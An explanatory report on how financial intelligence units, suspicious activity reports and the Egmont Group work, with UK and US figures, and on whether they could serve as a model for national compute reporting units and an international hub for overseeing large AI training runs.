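# Financial intelligence units and the Egmont Group as a model for an international AI reporting hub

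## How banks report suspicions, and what a compute report would be

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is a national office that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other private firms, analyses them, and passes the results to the police and other authorities. Almost every country has one, because international standards against money laundering (making the proceeds of crime look like honest income) call for it. Laundered money crosses borders easily, so FIUs also exchange information with each other, more than 160 of them as members of the Egmont Group. In the last few years, some writers on AI governance have pointed to this system as a model for reporting very large uses of computing power.

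### From the bank clerk to a foreign FIU

Suppose a furniture importer in country A has banked at the same branch for six years and turns over about €20,000 a month. One day it receives €480,000 from a company in country B that nobody at the branch has heard of, and within an hour it asks the bank to send nearly all of the money to an account in country C. The clerk handling the order can't see how it fits a furniture business and refers it to the bank's compliance officer. The compliance officer finds no invoice that would explain the sum and files a suspicious activity report (SAR), called a suspicious transaction report in international standards, with country A's FIU. The law requires the bank to file it, which makes the bank a reporting entity. In many countries casinos, estate agents and lawyers have the same duty.

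An analyst at the FIU looks up the importer's tax records, asks the bank for a year of statements, and finds that a different bank reported the importer's director in the spring. Some FIUs can also postpone or suspend transactions, which the Council of Europe's short overview, *Financial Intelligence Units*, lists among the extra powers an FIU may have.

The sender, though, is in country B, and country A's analyst has no access to records there. So the analyst writes to country B's FIU over the Egmont Secure Web, the encrypted network that Egmont members share. Country B's FIU replies that the sending company won a hospital contract last month and has delivered nothing. Country A's FIU may use this for its own analysis, but the rule of prior consent requires it to ask country B's FIU before giving the information to anyone else. Country B's FIU agrees, and country A's FIU sends the police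 a short file on the importer, the director and the hospital money. Passing an FIU's information or analysis to police, prosecutors or other authorities is called dissemination. Country A's FIU also tells country C's FIU about the account there. This is a spontaneous disclosure, meaning information that one FIU sends another without being asked.

The police usually treat the file as a lead and have to gather their own evidence for a court. The process often fails before then. The Egmont Group's *EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), a comparison of countries in one of its European regions, found recurring weaknesses: poor-quality reports, FIUs short of staff and analytical capacity, police who used the FIUs' work unevenly, and slow cooperation between countries. The better performers had enough resources and a system for prioritizing reports, and they routinely sent out findings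 without waiting for a request.

### What makes an office an FIU

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 created in 1989, sets the anti-money-laundering standards that countries write into their own laws. National agencies started the Egmont Group in 1995 so that FIUs could exchange information.

Recommendation 29 of the current FATF standards (FATF, 2012, last amended in June 2026) defines an FIU as a "national centre for the receipt and analysis of" suspicious transaction reports and other information relevant to money laundering, terrorist financing, and the crimes that produced the money (predicate offences). It also disseminates the results of that analysis. The Egmont Group (2013) adopts the same definition in its Charter and binds its members to it. An FIU should be able to ask reporting entities for more information, and should have timely access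 to the financial, administrative and police records it needs.

A financial intelligence unit's first function is to receive reports. These must include suspicious transaction reports, and national law may add others, such as reports of large cash transactions or wire transfers.

FIUs do two kinds of analysis. In operational analysis, they work on a particular case, identifying people and assets, tracing the money and looking for links between them, as the analyst did with the importer. In strategic analysis, they look for trends. Suppose that over a year forty reports mention small import firms that each received one large sum from a building company in country B. Together the reports suggest a method that would not stand out in any one of them, and the FIU can describe it to other state bodies. FATF encourages FIUs to use software for this, but says it cannot fully replace human judgement.

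An FIU may send material to other authorities on its own initiative or at their request. When the police ask for something, the FIU decides whether to analyse the matter and what to send. When it sends material unprompted, it should be selective so that recipients can concentrate on the cases that matter. An FIU may be part of a larger body, such as a ministry or a police force, provided that its core functions stay distinct from those of its host.

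### Suspicion, thresholds and secrecy

A firm files a SAR when somebody judges a transaction suspicious, but it files a threshold report whenever a transaction exceeds a fixed amount, whether or not anyone finds it odd. The best-known example is the American duty to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. The rule is cheap to apply and hard to argue with, but it's also easy to evade, since anyone who knows the figure can split a large deposit into several small ones. This is called structuring, and it is now an offence in itself under US law. According to Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and banks mostly ignored it. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid them.

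Two legal rules protect the SAR, and in Recommendation 21 FATF asks countries to adopt both. One forbids tipping off, which means disclosing that a report has gone or is about to go to the FIU. If the clerk warned the furniture importer, the importer could empty the account, shred the paperwork and call the director. The ban is somewhat awkward for large banks, whose branches need to share information about the same customer, and in November 2017 FATF amended the Recommendation to clarify how the ban applies to information-sharing within a financial group.

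The other rule is good-faith protection. A bank that files a SAR gives the state a customer's confidential information, which would ordinarily breach its contract and perhaps a secrecy law. The rule shields the bank and its staff from civil and criminal liability for that breach if they reported honestly, even if they did not know what the crime was or there turned out to be none. Without this protection, a cautious bank would report only the cases it could prove. But a protected bank risks little by filing a weak report and a good deal by failing to file a strong one, which may partly explain why poor-quality reports are a common complaint. The customer may never learn of a mistaken report and so have no chance to correct it.

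### From payments to chips

AI developers build their models on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. In a training run, thousands of these chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar-looking term FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works.

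The sum is simple. Let 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, run for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

10<sup>4</sup> chips × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds = 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If these run at 40% of their top speed, the run comes to about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is still above the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026).

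Most developers don't own 10,000 chips but rent them from a compute provider, a firm that rents out or operates large numbers of AI chips, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Egan and Heim observe that cloud companies bill by the hour, so they already have the figures needed to work out a customer's total FLOP. The run above would appear on the invoice as 21.6 million chip-hours. The comparison with a bank is a little loose here, because a bank knows the exact amount of a payment, while an invoice shows only the most computation the chips could have done. To narrow the estimate, the provider needs data on how busy the chips were, which providers can generally get.

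A compute report is a report to a government about a large or suspicious use of AI chips, filed by a compute provider or an AI developer. Proposals for such reports resemble both kinds of financial report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes something close to a threshold report, but filed on a schedule. Twice a year, cloud providers would list the total FLOP that each customer used, backed by billing records, for the Bureau of Industry and Security (the US Commerce Department's export-control office) or for accredited auditors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes something closer to the SAR, in which cloud providers would be legally required to keep customer records and report suspicious activity to oversight bodies.

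Egan and Heim suggest some possible signs of suspicious activity: a customer's funding has no clear source, it asks for far more computing power than today's leading models take to develop, or its usage looks like training when it said it would be running a finished model. The rules on secrecy would suit some reports better than others. A developer knows how many chips it rented, so learning of a routine report of the total would give it no warning, but learning that its provider had reported doubts about its stated purpose might. Protection for companies that report in good faith would matter for both kinds of report, since cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality much as banks do.

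A compute report also differs from a bank's report about AI. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Israel's anti-money-laundering authority instructs reporting bodies to file when suspicion arises through the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Those filings are ordinary SARs about suspected fraud involving AI tools, and they contain no information about who is training which AI models.

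A compute report could tell a government what type of job a customer ran (large-scale training or inference, say) and how much compute it used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that both can be worked out from non-confidential information, most of which providers already have. With the identity checks that the same proposals call for, an official could know that a certain company, with certain owners, used about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on what looks like training between March and June. An office that received reports from every provider in the country could also notice one customer renting from four providers at once, follow national trends in compute use and, after an accident, trace a system back to whoever paid for the chips.

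It would not learn what the model can do. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot establish what data went into a training run or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities. Size is also a rough proxy for danger. Egan and Heim mention small specialised models that already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and would fall far below any sensible threshold. Ansari adds that a developer can now make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model is in use, so an ability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might take only 10<sup>24</sup>.

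### The proposed correspondence

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal starts from the duty of banks to know their customers, and it names the American FIU, FATF and the Egmont Group as the institutions that make this duty work in finance. Ansari also looks for lessons in financial monitoring, and in the systems for reporting drug side effects and aviation safety problems. In the table's full comparison, the national compute unit and international hub on the right are hypothetical, and the last column gives the assumption behind each pairing.

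| In finance | For compute | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank (reporting entity) | Compute provider | Someone other than the developer controls the chips, or the developer reports on itself |
| Payment | Use of AI chips | The provider can measure the use and recognise an abnormal one |
| FIU | National compute unit, which would receive and analyse compute reports | Some authority has the legal power to act on what the unit passes on |
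| Egmont Group | Hub through which national compute units would exchange information | Several countries have such units, and their laws allow them to share |

The first pairing leaves out companies that train on chips in their own buildings. Ansari's earlier *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that financial regulation works through intermediaries, and these companies use none. Heim and colleagues would include them by counting firms that mainly supply their own chips as compute providers, but those firms would then be reporting on themselves. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also notes the objection that requiring cloud providers to check their customers conflicts with other rules, including privacy rules.

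A developer might evade a compute threshold by structuring, splitting a project among several providers so that each part stays below the threshold, just as a depositor can split $50,000 into small sums. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore calls for a platform on which cloud providers share information, though Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. A national office that saw all the reports might avoid some of these problems, which is perhaps the best argument for having one. It would also have far fewer reports to read than an FIU does. Egan and Heim expected their threshold, set at about the size of GPT-4's training run, to cover only a handful of models at the time. They put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at an estimated $274.1 billion in 2022.

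The analogy between an FIU and a national compute unit looks weaker on closer inspection. Banks report suspected crimes, which the police know how to handle. Training a large model is legal nearly everywhere, so if a compute unit learned of a surprising run, no one could act on it without a law such as a ban on serving certain customers or a duty to declare runs above a certain size. A US executive order, since revoked, included a reporting requirement of the second kind.

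*The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units*, a page by the American FIU, FinCEN, describes Egmont as starting in 1995 with a small number of national agencies looking for ways to cooperate. Those agencies already had reports to exchange. National compute units do not yet exist, so an AI reporting hub founded today would have none to connect.

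## National units at work in the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American FIUs both receive far more reports than their staff can read. Staff at the British unit pick out the urgent ones for the police and answer firms' requests for permission to make payments the firms find suspicious. The American unit puts more of its effort into a central database, which several hundred agencies search directly. A national compute unit would also have to decide how much effort to put into sorting reports itself and how much into a database that other agencies can search.

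### A report's path through the British unit

The UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU) is part of the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. It received 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to March 2025. According to UKFIU's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*, banks, building societies and payment companies sent about 86% of them. Cryptocurrency exchanges sent 14,153, casinos and bookmakers about 6,700, solicitors 2,194 and estate agents 890.

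Small firms fill in a web form on the NCA's SAR Portal, while large banks send their reports in bulk from their own computers. According to UKFIU's *SARs Annual Report 2024*, the portal replaced an older system during 2023–24 and has more than 180 new structured fields. Each structured field holds one kind of item, such as an account number, so software can match it against other reports without anyone reading the clerk's description of what happened.

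Firms can also add a reference code to a report so that analysts can find all the reports on the same fraud together. In April 2026 the UK's taskforce of banks and police warned its members about criminals who use AI to fake identity documents and faces. In *SARs in Action* (2026), UKFIU's magazine for reporting firms, the NCA asked firms to enter the code 0801-NECC in any report on this fraud.

UKFIU staff search incoming SARs every day for ones to fast-track. Of the 872,048 SARs received in 2023–24, they read and triaged 60,671 (about 7%) for potentially significant intelligence and sent 47,005 (about 5%) to law enforcement. Both figures rose by more than a quarter in a year. The unit also sends reports that may concern terrorism to counter-terrorism police, and sent 1,101 in 2024–25.

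Most other reports wait in the database until an investigator searches for a name or an account. Police officers and other authorised investigators have used a search system called Arena, and the UKFIU trained 430 officers on it in 2023–24. A replacement, the SARs Digital Service, had over 1,600 law-enforcement users by May 2026, when the UKFIU (2026) opened it to every body that already had permission to use SARs. The unit also searches the database itself. By comparing SARs with travellers' cash declarations from the tax authority, HMRC, it found six cases worth referring in 2023–24, which seems a small return.

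A case in the UKFIU's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) involved both routes. A man paid someone who had promised to find him a lawyer. When he refused to pay more, the suspect threatened him, and he reported it. Investigators searched the SARs and found several firms' reports, some of which the UKFIU had already fast-tracked. Those reports helped them find several of the suspect's accounts, possible accomplices and more victims. The booklets are meant to encourage firms to report, so they present successful cases, which can't show how often a search finds anything.

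### Asking before acting

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person who handles money while suspecting that it comes from crime can commit money laundering. The furniture importer's bank from the previous section could therefore commit this offence if it filed a SAR and then sent the €480,000 abroad. The bank can avoid liability by describing the payment to the NCA and asking for consent, which the UKFIU calls a "defence against money laundering" (DAML) request. If the NCA consents, the bank has a defence for that payment, but the consent doesn't protect anyone else or certify that the money is clean.

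The UKFIU has seven full working days to decide, starting on the first working day after the request. If the bank asks on a Monday, the period ends at the close of Wednesday the following week. While it waits, the bank must not make the payment, but it may keep checking its files as long as it doesn't tip off the customer. UKFIU staff consider the risk, whether police already have an interest in the customer, and the chance of recovering the money. They may ask the bank for more details. If the answer is late or not detailed enough, they can close the request, and the bank has to make a new one, which starts another seven-day period.

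If the UKFIU does not reply by the deadline, the bank may treat the silence as consent. If the UKFIU refuses consent, the payment stays blocked for a moratorium of 31 calendar days while the police investigate. A court can extend the moratorium in steps by up to 186 more days, for a total of about seven months. During that time investigators usually seek an account freezing order, with which a court blocks a bank account while they establish where the money came from. If they get no order before the moratorium ends, the bank may make the payment.

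The UKFIU usually answers well inside its deadline. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an average response time of 2.8 days for 2024–25, down from 3.11 the year before. The sums in the table are what the unit calls funds "denied" to suspected criminals, including money in frozen accounts, which the owner may still get back. The figures for the last year come from *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a summary by IPA, a professional body for insolvency practitioners.

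| Year to March | DAML requests | Freezing, restraint and forfeiture orders | Sum denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 74,431 | 1,639 | £272.7m |
| 2024 | 57,081 | 1,785 | £240.1m |
| 2025 | 57,666 | 2,048 | £382.6m |

The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that a single request, involving one customer, accounted for more than £103 million of the record sum in the last row. Without it, the total would have been under £280 million, less than the roughly £306 million of 2021–22. The number of orders, which has risen each year, is a better guide to how much the procedure is used.

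In the year to March 2024 the UKFIU refused 2,881 requests, about 5%, and expressly granted 10,419. It presumably closed most of the other 43,781 as incomplete or let them run out. Of the refusals, 1,797 led straight to action against the money, and the UKFIU later granted 906 after the police had used the extra time to look into them. In 1,804 of the refused cases the unit knew of no earlier police investigation, so the request probably first brought the money to the police's attention. UKFIU's *SARs Booklet* (2026) describes two groups that stole more than £300,000 by passing it off as charity spending. The UKFIU refused a request, police froze a little over £10,000, and members of the groups went to prison on convictions that didn't depend on the frozen money.

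The procedure also changes who reports. Only about 5% of the SARs from fully licensed banks in 2024–25 were DAML requests, compared with 59% of those from solicitors, 63% of those from universities and 79% of those from dealers in high-value goods. A solicitor who holds the deposit for a house purchase can't easily withdraw from the sale, so a defence is worth asking for. Many of these firms might report very little if they didn't need permission.

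A compute unit could use the same deadline when a cloud company asks permission to rent 10,000 chips to a customer it has doubts about, but a refusal would not be binding without a new law. The decision would also be less urgent, because a payment can leave the country in seconds, while a training run takes weeks or months and the provider could still stop it on the fortieth day.

### The American unit and its database

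The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is a bureau of the US Treasury. An American bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after it first detects the facts behind its suspicion, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It doesn't normally need permission to make a suspicious payment in the meantime, so some investigations begin after the money has gone.

FinCEN runs a faster channel for fraud victims, the Rapid Response Program, in which it asks FIUs abroad to help stop stolen funds. The program handled cases worth $362.6 million in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Its partners froze half of that sum, and victims got $95.5 million back.

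The American threshold report for cash above $10,000 is called a currency transaction report, and a bank has 15 days to file it. The bank adds up a customer's cash over one business day, even if the customer used several branches or accounts (Accounting Today, *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*). Three deposits of $4,000, $4,000 and $3,000 in one business day therefore trigger a report.

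In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. It also received 1.8 million reports of foreign bank accounts, about 420,000 reports from ordinary businesses that had taken more than $10,000 in cash, and about 132,000 reports of cash crossing the border. About 335,000 firms and other filers sent reports. The UK has no general duty to report large cash deposits, so the British unit relies almost entirely on SARs.

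All of this goes into one database. FinCEN gives 464 federal, state and local agencies a search tool for it, and their staff made 2.52 million searches in the year. Some federal agencies have connected the data to their own systems, and those connections account for another 61.4 million searches. Together, that is about 175,000 searches a day. FinCEN's own analysts sent out about 540 reports in the same year.

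Much of the sorting therefore happens outside the unit. According to the IRS (the US tax authority), SAR review teams in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to go through new filings and decide which agency will follow up a lead. The IRS's criminal investigators lead or take part in every team, and the teams seized assets worth $385.4 million between 2023 and 2025.

FinCEN probably has too few staff to read every suspicious activity report (SAR) itself. Kellerman, in *FinCEN and the Data Dilemma*, puts its staff at about 300. He calculates that if half of them had done nothing but read SARs in 2023, each would have had to read at least 118 every working day. At the 2025 volume, the figure would be about 123. From 2014 to 2022, the number of SARs grew by 124% and the staff by 3%. FATF's 2018 evaluation of the UK found that the British unit was also understaffed and had too few analytical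 tools.

Kellerman argues that the volume of SARs matters less if an FIU treats them as searchable data and stops expecting a person to read each one. He also points out that this weakens privacy. The SAR was a compromise in which the state saw a customer's private records only when a bank had reason to be suspicious. With millions of reports in a database that hundreds of agencies can search, the state holds something much closer to a general record of people's finances.

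### How many reports anyone uses

No single figure gives the share of reports that somebody uses. The available measures count different things.

The IRS's criminal investigators publish the most detailed figures on how they use financial reports. They searched FinCEN's database in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, and in 88.6% of the investigations they opened, the main subject already had at least one filing. The second figure is weak evidence that the database is useful, because there are more than 20 million cash reports a year, and a person with a cash business may well have one whether or not they are a criminal. A better test is the share of investigations that began with a filing, which was 11.7% for the IRS.

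According to FinCEN, 89.3% of the investigations that began with a filing began with a SAR and 9.2% with a cash report. So SARs started about one in ten of all the IRS's new criminal investigations, and cash reports about one in a hundred. Yet 66.8% of the new investigations had a subject with a cash report on file. The typical cash report in an investigation was for only about $12,000, and the IRS says such reports often help to prove a crime such as structuring. Threshold reports seem to be poor at starting cases but fairly good at adding evidence to them. This is a concern for compute reporting, where several proposals rely on fixed thresholds.

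The FBI's figures give a lower bound on how many SARs are relevant to one agency. About 20,000 of the SARs in fiscal year 2025 named someone the FBI was investigating under five of its programmes, which include financial crime, terrorism and corruption. That is around 0.4% of the year's total, and some reports may be counted under more than one programme. Even so, a small share of reports can be relevant to many cases. SARs or cash reports were linked to 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

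Two American studies examined how often law enforcement uses the reports. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members and found that at the median bank, about 4% of SARs had led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure is probably too low, because the institute wants lighter reporting duties and investigators who find a report in the database needn't contact the bank. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2024 that law enforcement had looked up only about 5% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That 5% is not far from the share of SARs that the UKFIU sends on, although the British figure leaves out reports the police find by searching.

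In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users of the database, 90% said it helped them identify new leads. FinCEN cautions that a low response rate may limit what can be concluded from the survey.

### Why firms report too much

Many SARs give the authorities little information because firms file them to protect themselves from penalties for failing to report. Kellerman calls this practice, known as defensive filing, widely understood. In the UK, an employee of a regulated firm who fails to report a suspicion can go to prison for up to five years. In its 2019 review of the system, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, blamed over-reporting partly on this personal liability and partly on confusion about what counts as suspicion. In the US, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, most of it on TD Bank, for failings that included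 not reporting suspicious transactions.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models how fines affect banks' reporting of suspicious transactions. In his model, a bank knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious, and it pays a fine if it fails to report one that turns out to be criminal. Raising the fine makes the bank report more, which helps at first. But if the fine is too high, the bank reports nearly everything, and the government, which can investigate only a limited number of cases, can no longer tell which transactions the bank found suspicious. Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

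That is a theory, and defensive filing is hard to measure because the form doesn't show a firm's motive. A weak report may come from a frightened compliance officer or from one who had little information. The UK unintentionally ran something like a test in January 2023. A bank may operate an account without asking for consent when the suspicious sum is below a threshold, and the government raised that threshold from £250 to £1,000. DAML requests fell by 23% the next year. Refusals rose from 1,995 to 2,881, and the UKFIU saw no marked effect on the sums denied. Many of the lost requests had evidently been of little use to the police. The new portal and better targeting by UKFIU staff may explain part of the rise in refusals.

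A bad rule can flood an FIU with reports even when banks are not reporting out of fear. Dutch firms must report transactions that fit objective indicators. In 2019, one indicator covered transactions linked to countries the European Commission had designated as high-risk. Kellerman found that this indicator produced 1,921,737 of the 2,462,973 reports the Dutch FIU received that year. The FIU judged 686 of the indicator's reports suspicious, about one in 2,800. It got the indicator changed, and the number of reports fell sharply the next year.

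A compute threshold could go wrong in the same way, especially if legislators set it low and chips get faster. Defensive filing might be less of a problem, since there are few large cloud companies and a compute unit could phone them all. But a provider facing a heavy fine would have strong reason to report any customer who used a lot of chips and seemed slightly unusual.

### The FinCEN Files

On 20 September 2020 BuzzFeed News, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and more than a hundred media partners began publishing stories from a leak of FinCEN documents. The leak contained over 2,100 SARs, in which banks had flagged about $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. The leaked reports made up less than 0.02% of the SARs that firms filed from 2011 to 2017. Some of the documents had been collected for congressional committees investigating Russian interference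 in the 2016 election.

BuzzFeed did not name its source. Natalie Mayflower Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, had pleaded guilty in January 2020 to conspiring to disclose SARs to a reporter, and a judge sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021. Because she had lawful access, encrypting the database or keeping outsiders away from it would not have stopped her.

The stories embarrassed the banks more than the government. Several banks had filed SARs about a customer and then kept moving that customer's money, sometimes for years. American law generally allows this, because a SAR informs the authorities without holding up the payment. Readers could easily mistake a SAR, which records only a suspicion, for proof that the bank knew of a crime. The stories also made public suspicions that the people named in the reports may never have heard of.

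FinCEN had warned three weeks before publication that disclosing SARs is a crime that can compromise investigations and endanger those who file. It's hard to say whether the leak made firms more reluctant to report. The number of American SARs has kept rising since, from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, but filing is a legal duty, and a bank could comply while writing less in each report.

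Wide access makes the database useful, but it also makes this kind of leak more likely. The UK has the same problem on a smaller scale, with eight breaches of SAR confidentiality in 2023–24 and seven the year before. A store of compute reports would hold commercial secrets, such as the size of a developer's next model, and perhaps signs of military projects. A leak of 2,000 entries from it could do more harm than the FinCEN Files did to the banks. But far fewer officials would need to see it, so a government could let a few dozen people read the entries and give other agencies answers to specific questions.

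### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Both governments have recently tried to cut the number of low-value reports. The British changes are small and technical. In July 2025 the government raised the amount below which a bank can operate an account without asking for consent again, from £1,000 to £3,000. On 12 December 2025 the UKFIU replaced all its earlier guidance with three new documents covering the portal, how to write a SAR, and how to ask for a defence (Comsure, *December 2025 Important updates to UK SARs guidance*, 2026).

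In 2026 the UKFIU turned to duplicate reports of fraud. When a fraudster tricks somebody into sending money, the victim's bank tells the receiving bank, and both used to file a SAR about the same payment. The victim's bank may now choose not to file once it has told the receiving bank, which has more information because it holds the suspect's account. The NCA and the financial regulator support the change but left the decision to each firm, so a bank that fears prosecution may well keep filing.

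The American changes go further, with some reducing reporting and others increasing it. In March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring American companies to report who ultimately owns them, which removed information that investigators might have used alongside SARs. That month it also lowered the cash reporting threshold from $10,000 to $200 for certain businesses near the Mexican border, such as currency exchanges, then raised it to $1,000 in September.

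In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to banks' common questions about SARs. A payment just under $10,000 is not by itself a reason to file. A bank doesn't have to write down why it decided not to file, or run a separate review of a customer after every SAR to see whether the activity has continued. The answers address defensive filing, since banks had been doing these things mainly to satisfy examiners. A Senate bill that month proposed raising the threshold for cash reports to $30,000.

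Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), a law firm's note on FinCEN's annual review, reports that the bureau claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation. That figure does not show whether the lost reports would have been useful. FinCEN has also proposed rules to pay whistleblowers who report violations, so it may come to rely slightly more on insiders and less on routine reports.

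### Four types of unit

The British unit sits inside a law-enforcement agency, and the American one inside a finance ministry. FIUs usually fall into four types according to where they sit. An administrative FIU belongs to a ministry, a central bank or a regulator, or stands alone as a separate agency. A law-enforcement FIU is part of a police body, and a judicial FIU is part of a prosecutor's office. A hybrid combines two of these. In 2025 the Egmont Group surveyed its members, and 139 of its then 182 replied. Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* gives the results:

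| Type of FIU | Number |
|---|---|
| Administrative | 102 |
| Law enforcement | 18 |
| Judicial | 2 |
| Hybrid: administrative and law enforcement | 8 |
| Hybrid: judicial and law enforcement | 7 |
| Hybrid: administrative and judicial | 2 |

An administrative unit stands between the banks and the police, so a bank may find it easier to share a customer's details with the unit than with a detective. However, this adds a step before anyone can act, and the police may ignore what the unit sends them. A law-enforcement unit can pass a lead to investigators in the same building, but firms may see it as the police and become more guarded.

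An FIU's type doesn't determine its powers. Of the 139 units, 97 can postpone or suspend a transaction, far more than the number that belong to the police or the courts. Seventy can regulate and supervise the firms that report to them, 58 can freeze funds, and 18 can seize them. Only 22 can investigate or prosecute crimes.

The likely hosts for compute reports differ in much the same way. One of the proposals above would send twice-yearly reports to the US export-control office, which has its own investigators and can penalise companies. An institute that tests AI models usually has no investigators or power to penalise, though developers might talk to it more freely.

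## How Egmont members exchange information

The Egmont Group first met on 9 June 1995 at the Egmont Palace in Brussels, from which it takes its name. It had 13 founding FIUs, according to *It all began on June 9, 1995*, a note on the group's website. The group did not adopt a charter or set up its secretariat, in Canada, until 2007. By July 2026 it had 186 members, the newest being the FIUs of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026).

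Each FIU keeps its SARs in its own country, under its own laws, and the Egmont secretariat can't search them. Members share rules for requesting and providing information, and an encrypted network for sending it. An analyst in country A who wants to know about a company in country B has to write to country B's FIU and wait for somebody there to look. A common database would be faster, but governments that make it a crime to disclose a SAR would probably not hand millions of them to an international body, and a leak like the FinCEN Files would then expose every member's reports at once.

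The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) sets out the rules for exchange. The heads of the member FIUs adopted the principles in 2013 and have amended them three times, most heavily in July 2025, when they added ten, bringing the total to 46. Any change needs their consensus. The principles bind every member, and a unit that seriously breaks them can face a disciplinary process, but most are worded as things members "should" do, and a few are only encouragements.

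### One request from start to finish

Country A's analyst needs more reason to write to country B's FIU than the €480,000 the furniture importer received from an unknown company there. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a guide for FIUs from the Egmont Group, FATF, the international police organisation INTERPOL and UNODC (the UN's drugs and crime office), recommends that she first check what she can find in her own country. She should then send a request only if the answer is likely to add something to the case and she can reasonably expect a good reply in time. Her file covers the importer but not the sender, and only country B is likely to have records on the sender.

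Her request gives the names, account numbers and payment details. It also describes the case, any crime she suspects, the link to country B, and how she plans to use the answer. Country B's FIU needs these reasons partly to decide whether its own law allows it to reply. The request should cover no more than the case requires. If she wants ten years of the sender's statements, she has to explain why she needs that many. If she sends the same request to several FIUs at once, she has to explain how the case involves each of those countries, so she can't send the director's name to all 185 other members to see who responds.

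An FIU can mark a request urgent if it justifies doing so, for example because the money is about to leave an account. Since July 2025, an urgent request must also address prior consent for passing the answer on, so that the two FIUs don't have to negotiate it after the information has arrived. If the receiving FIU disagrees about the urgency, the two are supposed to discuss it. Police can use the same channel indirectly by having their own FIU send a question for them, provided that they make clear who wants the answer and why.

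Country B's FIU acknowledges the request and starts searching. It should be able to share everything it could obtain if the case were its own, not just the SARs it already holds. It may ask the sender's bank for statements or look up the company's owners. In practice, some FIUs can't do this. Evaluators of several European systems have recommended giving the FIU power to get information from financial firms even when nobody has filed a SAR.

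Egmont encourages units to reply within 30 business days, which is six weeks if there are no public holidays. An interim, partial or negative reply meets the target, so a unit can simply write that it has found nothing so far. This may be fast enough for ordinary analysis, but it is slow for money that is still moving. If British investigators requested information from abroad on the first day of the 31-day moratorium on a refused payment, the block could lapse eleven days before Egmont's target date for even an interim reply.

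The 2025 revision tries to address this. Under it, members should have ways to quickly share the information another unit needs to suspend a transaction, and an emergency procedure for urgent threats. Egmont also encourages members to find out beforehand whether the other unit has the power to stop a payment, since many units don't.

### Prior consent and the limits on use

When country B's FIU replies that the sender won a hospital contract and has delivered nothing, it should also state what country A may do with that information. Country A's FIU may use it only for the purpose behind the request. If the analyst asked in order to trace suspected laundering, country B's FIU must authorise any use of the same facts by the tax office to reassess the importer's tax bill. Country A's FIU also needs authorisation, unless country B has already given it, to put the material before a court or give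 it to another agency.

Country B's FIU should give consent promptly and as widely as it can. It may refuse only on four grounds:

- passing the information on would fall outside its own laws against money laundering and terrorist financing;
- it could impair a criminal investigation;
- it would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person, a company or country B itself;
- it would conflict in some other way with the fundamental principles of country B's law.

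The last two are broad, and a reluctant unit could probably fit most objections under one of them, but it has to refuse explicitly and give its reasons. Since May 2022, if the analyst has named the authorities she wants to inform and country B's FIU has not explicitly refused, she may assume that it agrees. The British consent procedure treats silence from the FIU in the same way, so in both cases an office that is too busy to respond does not hold up everyone else.

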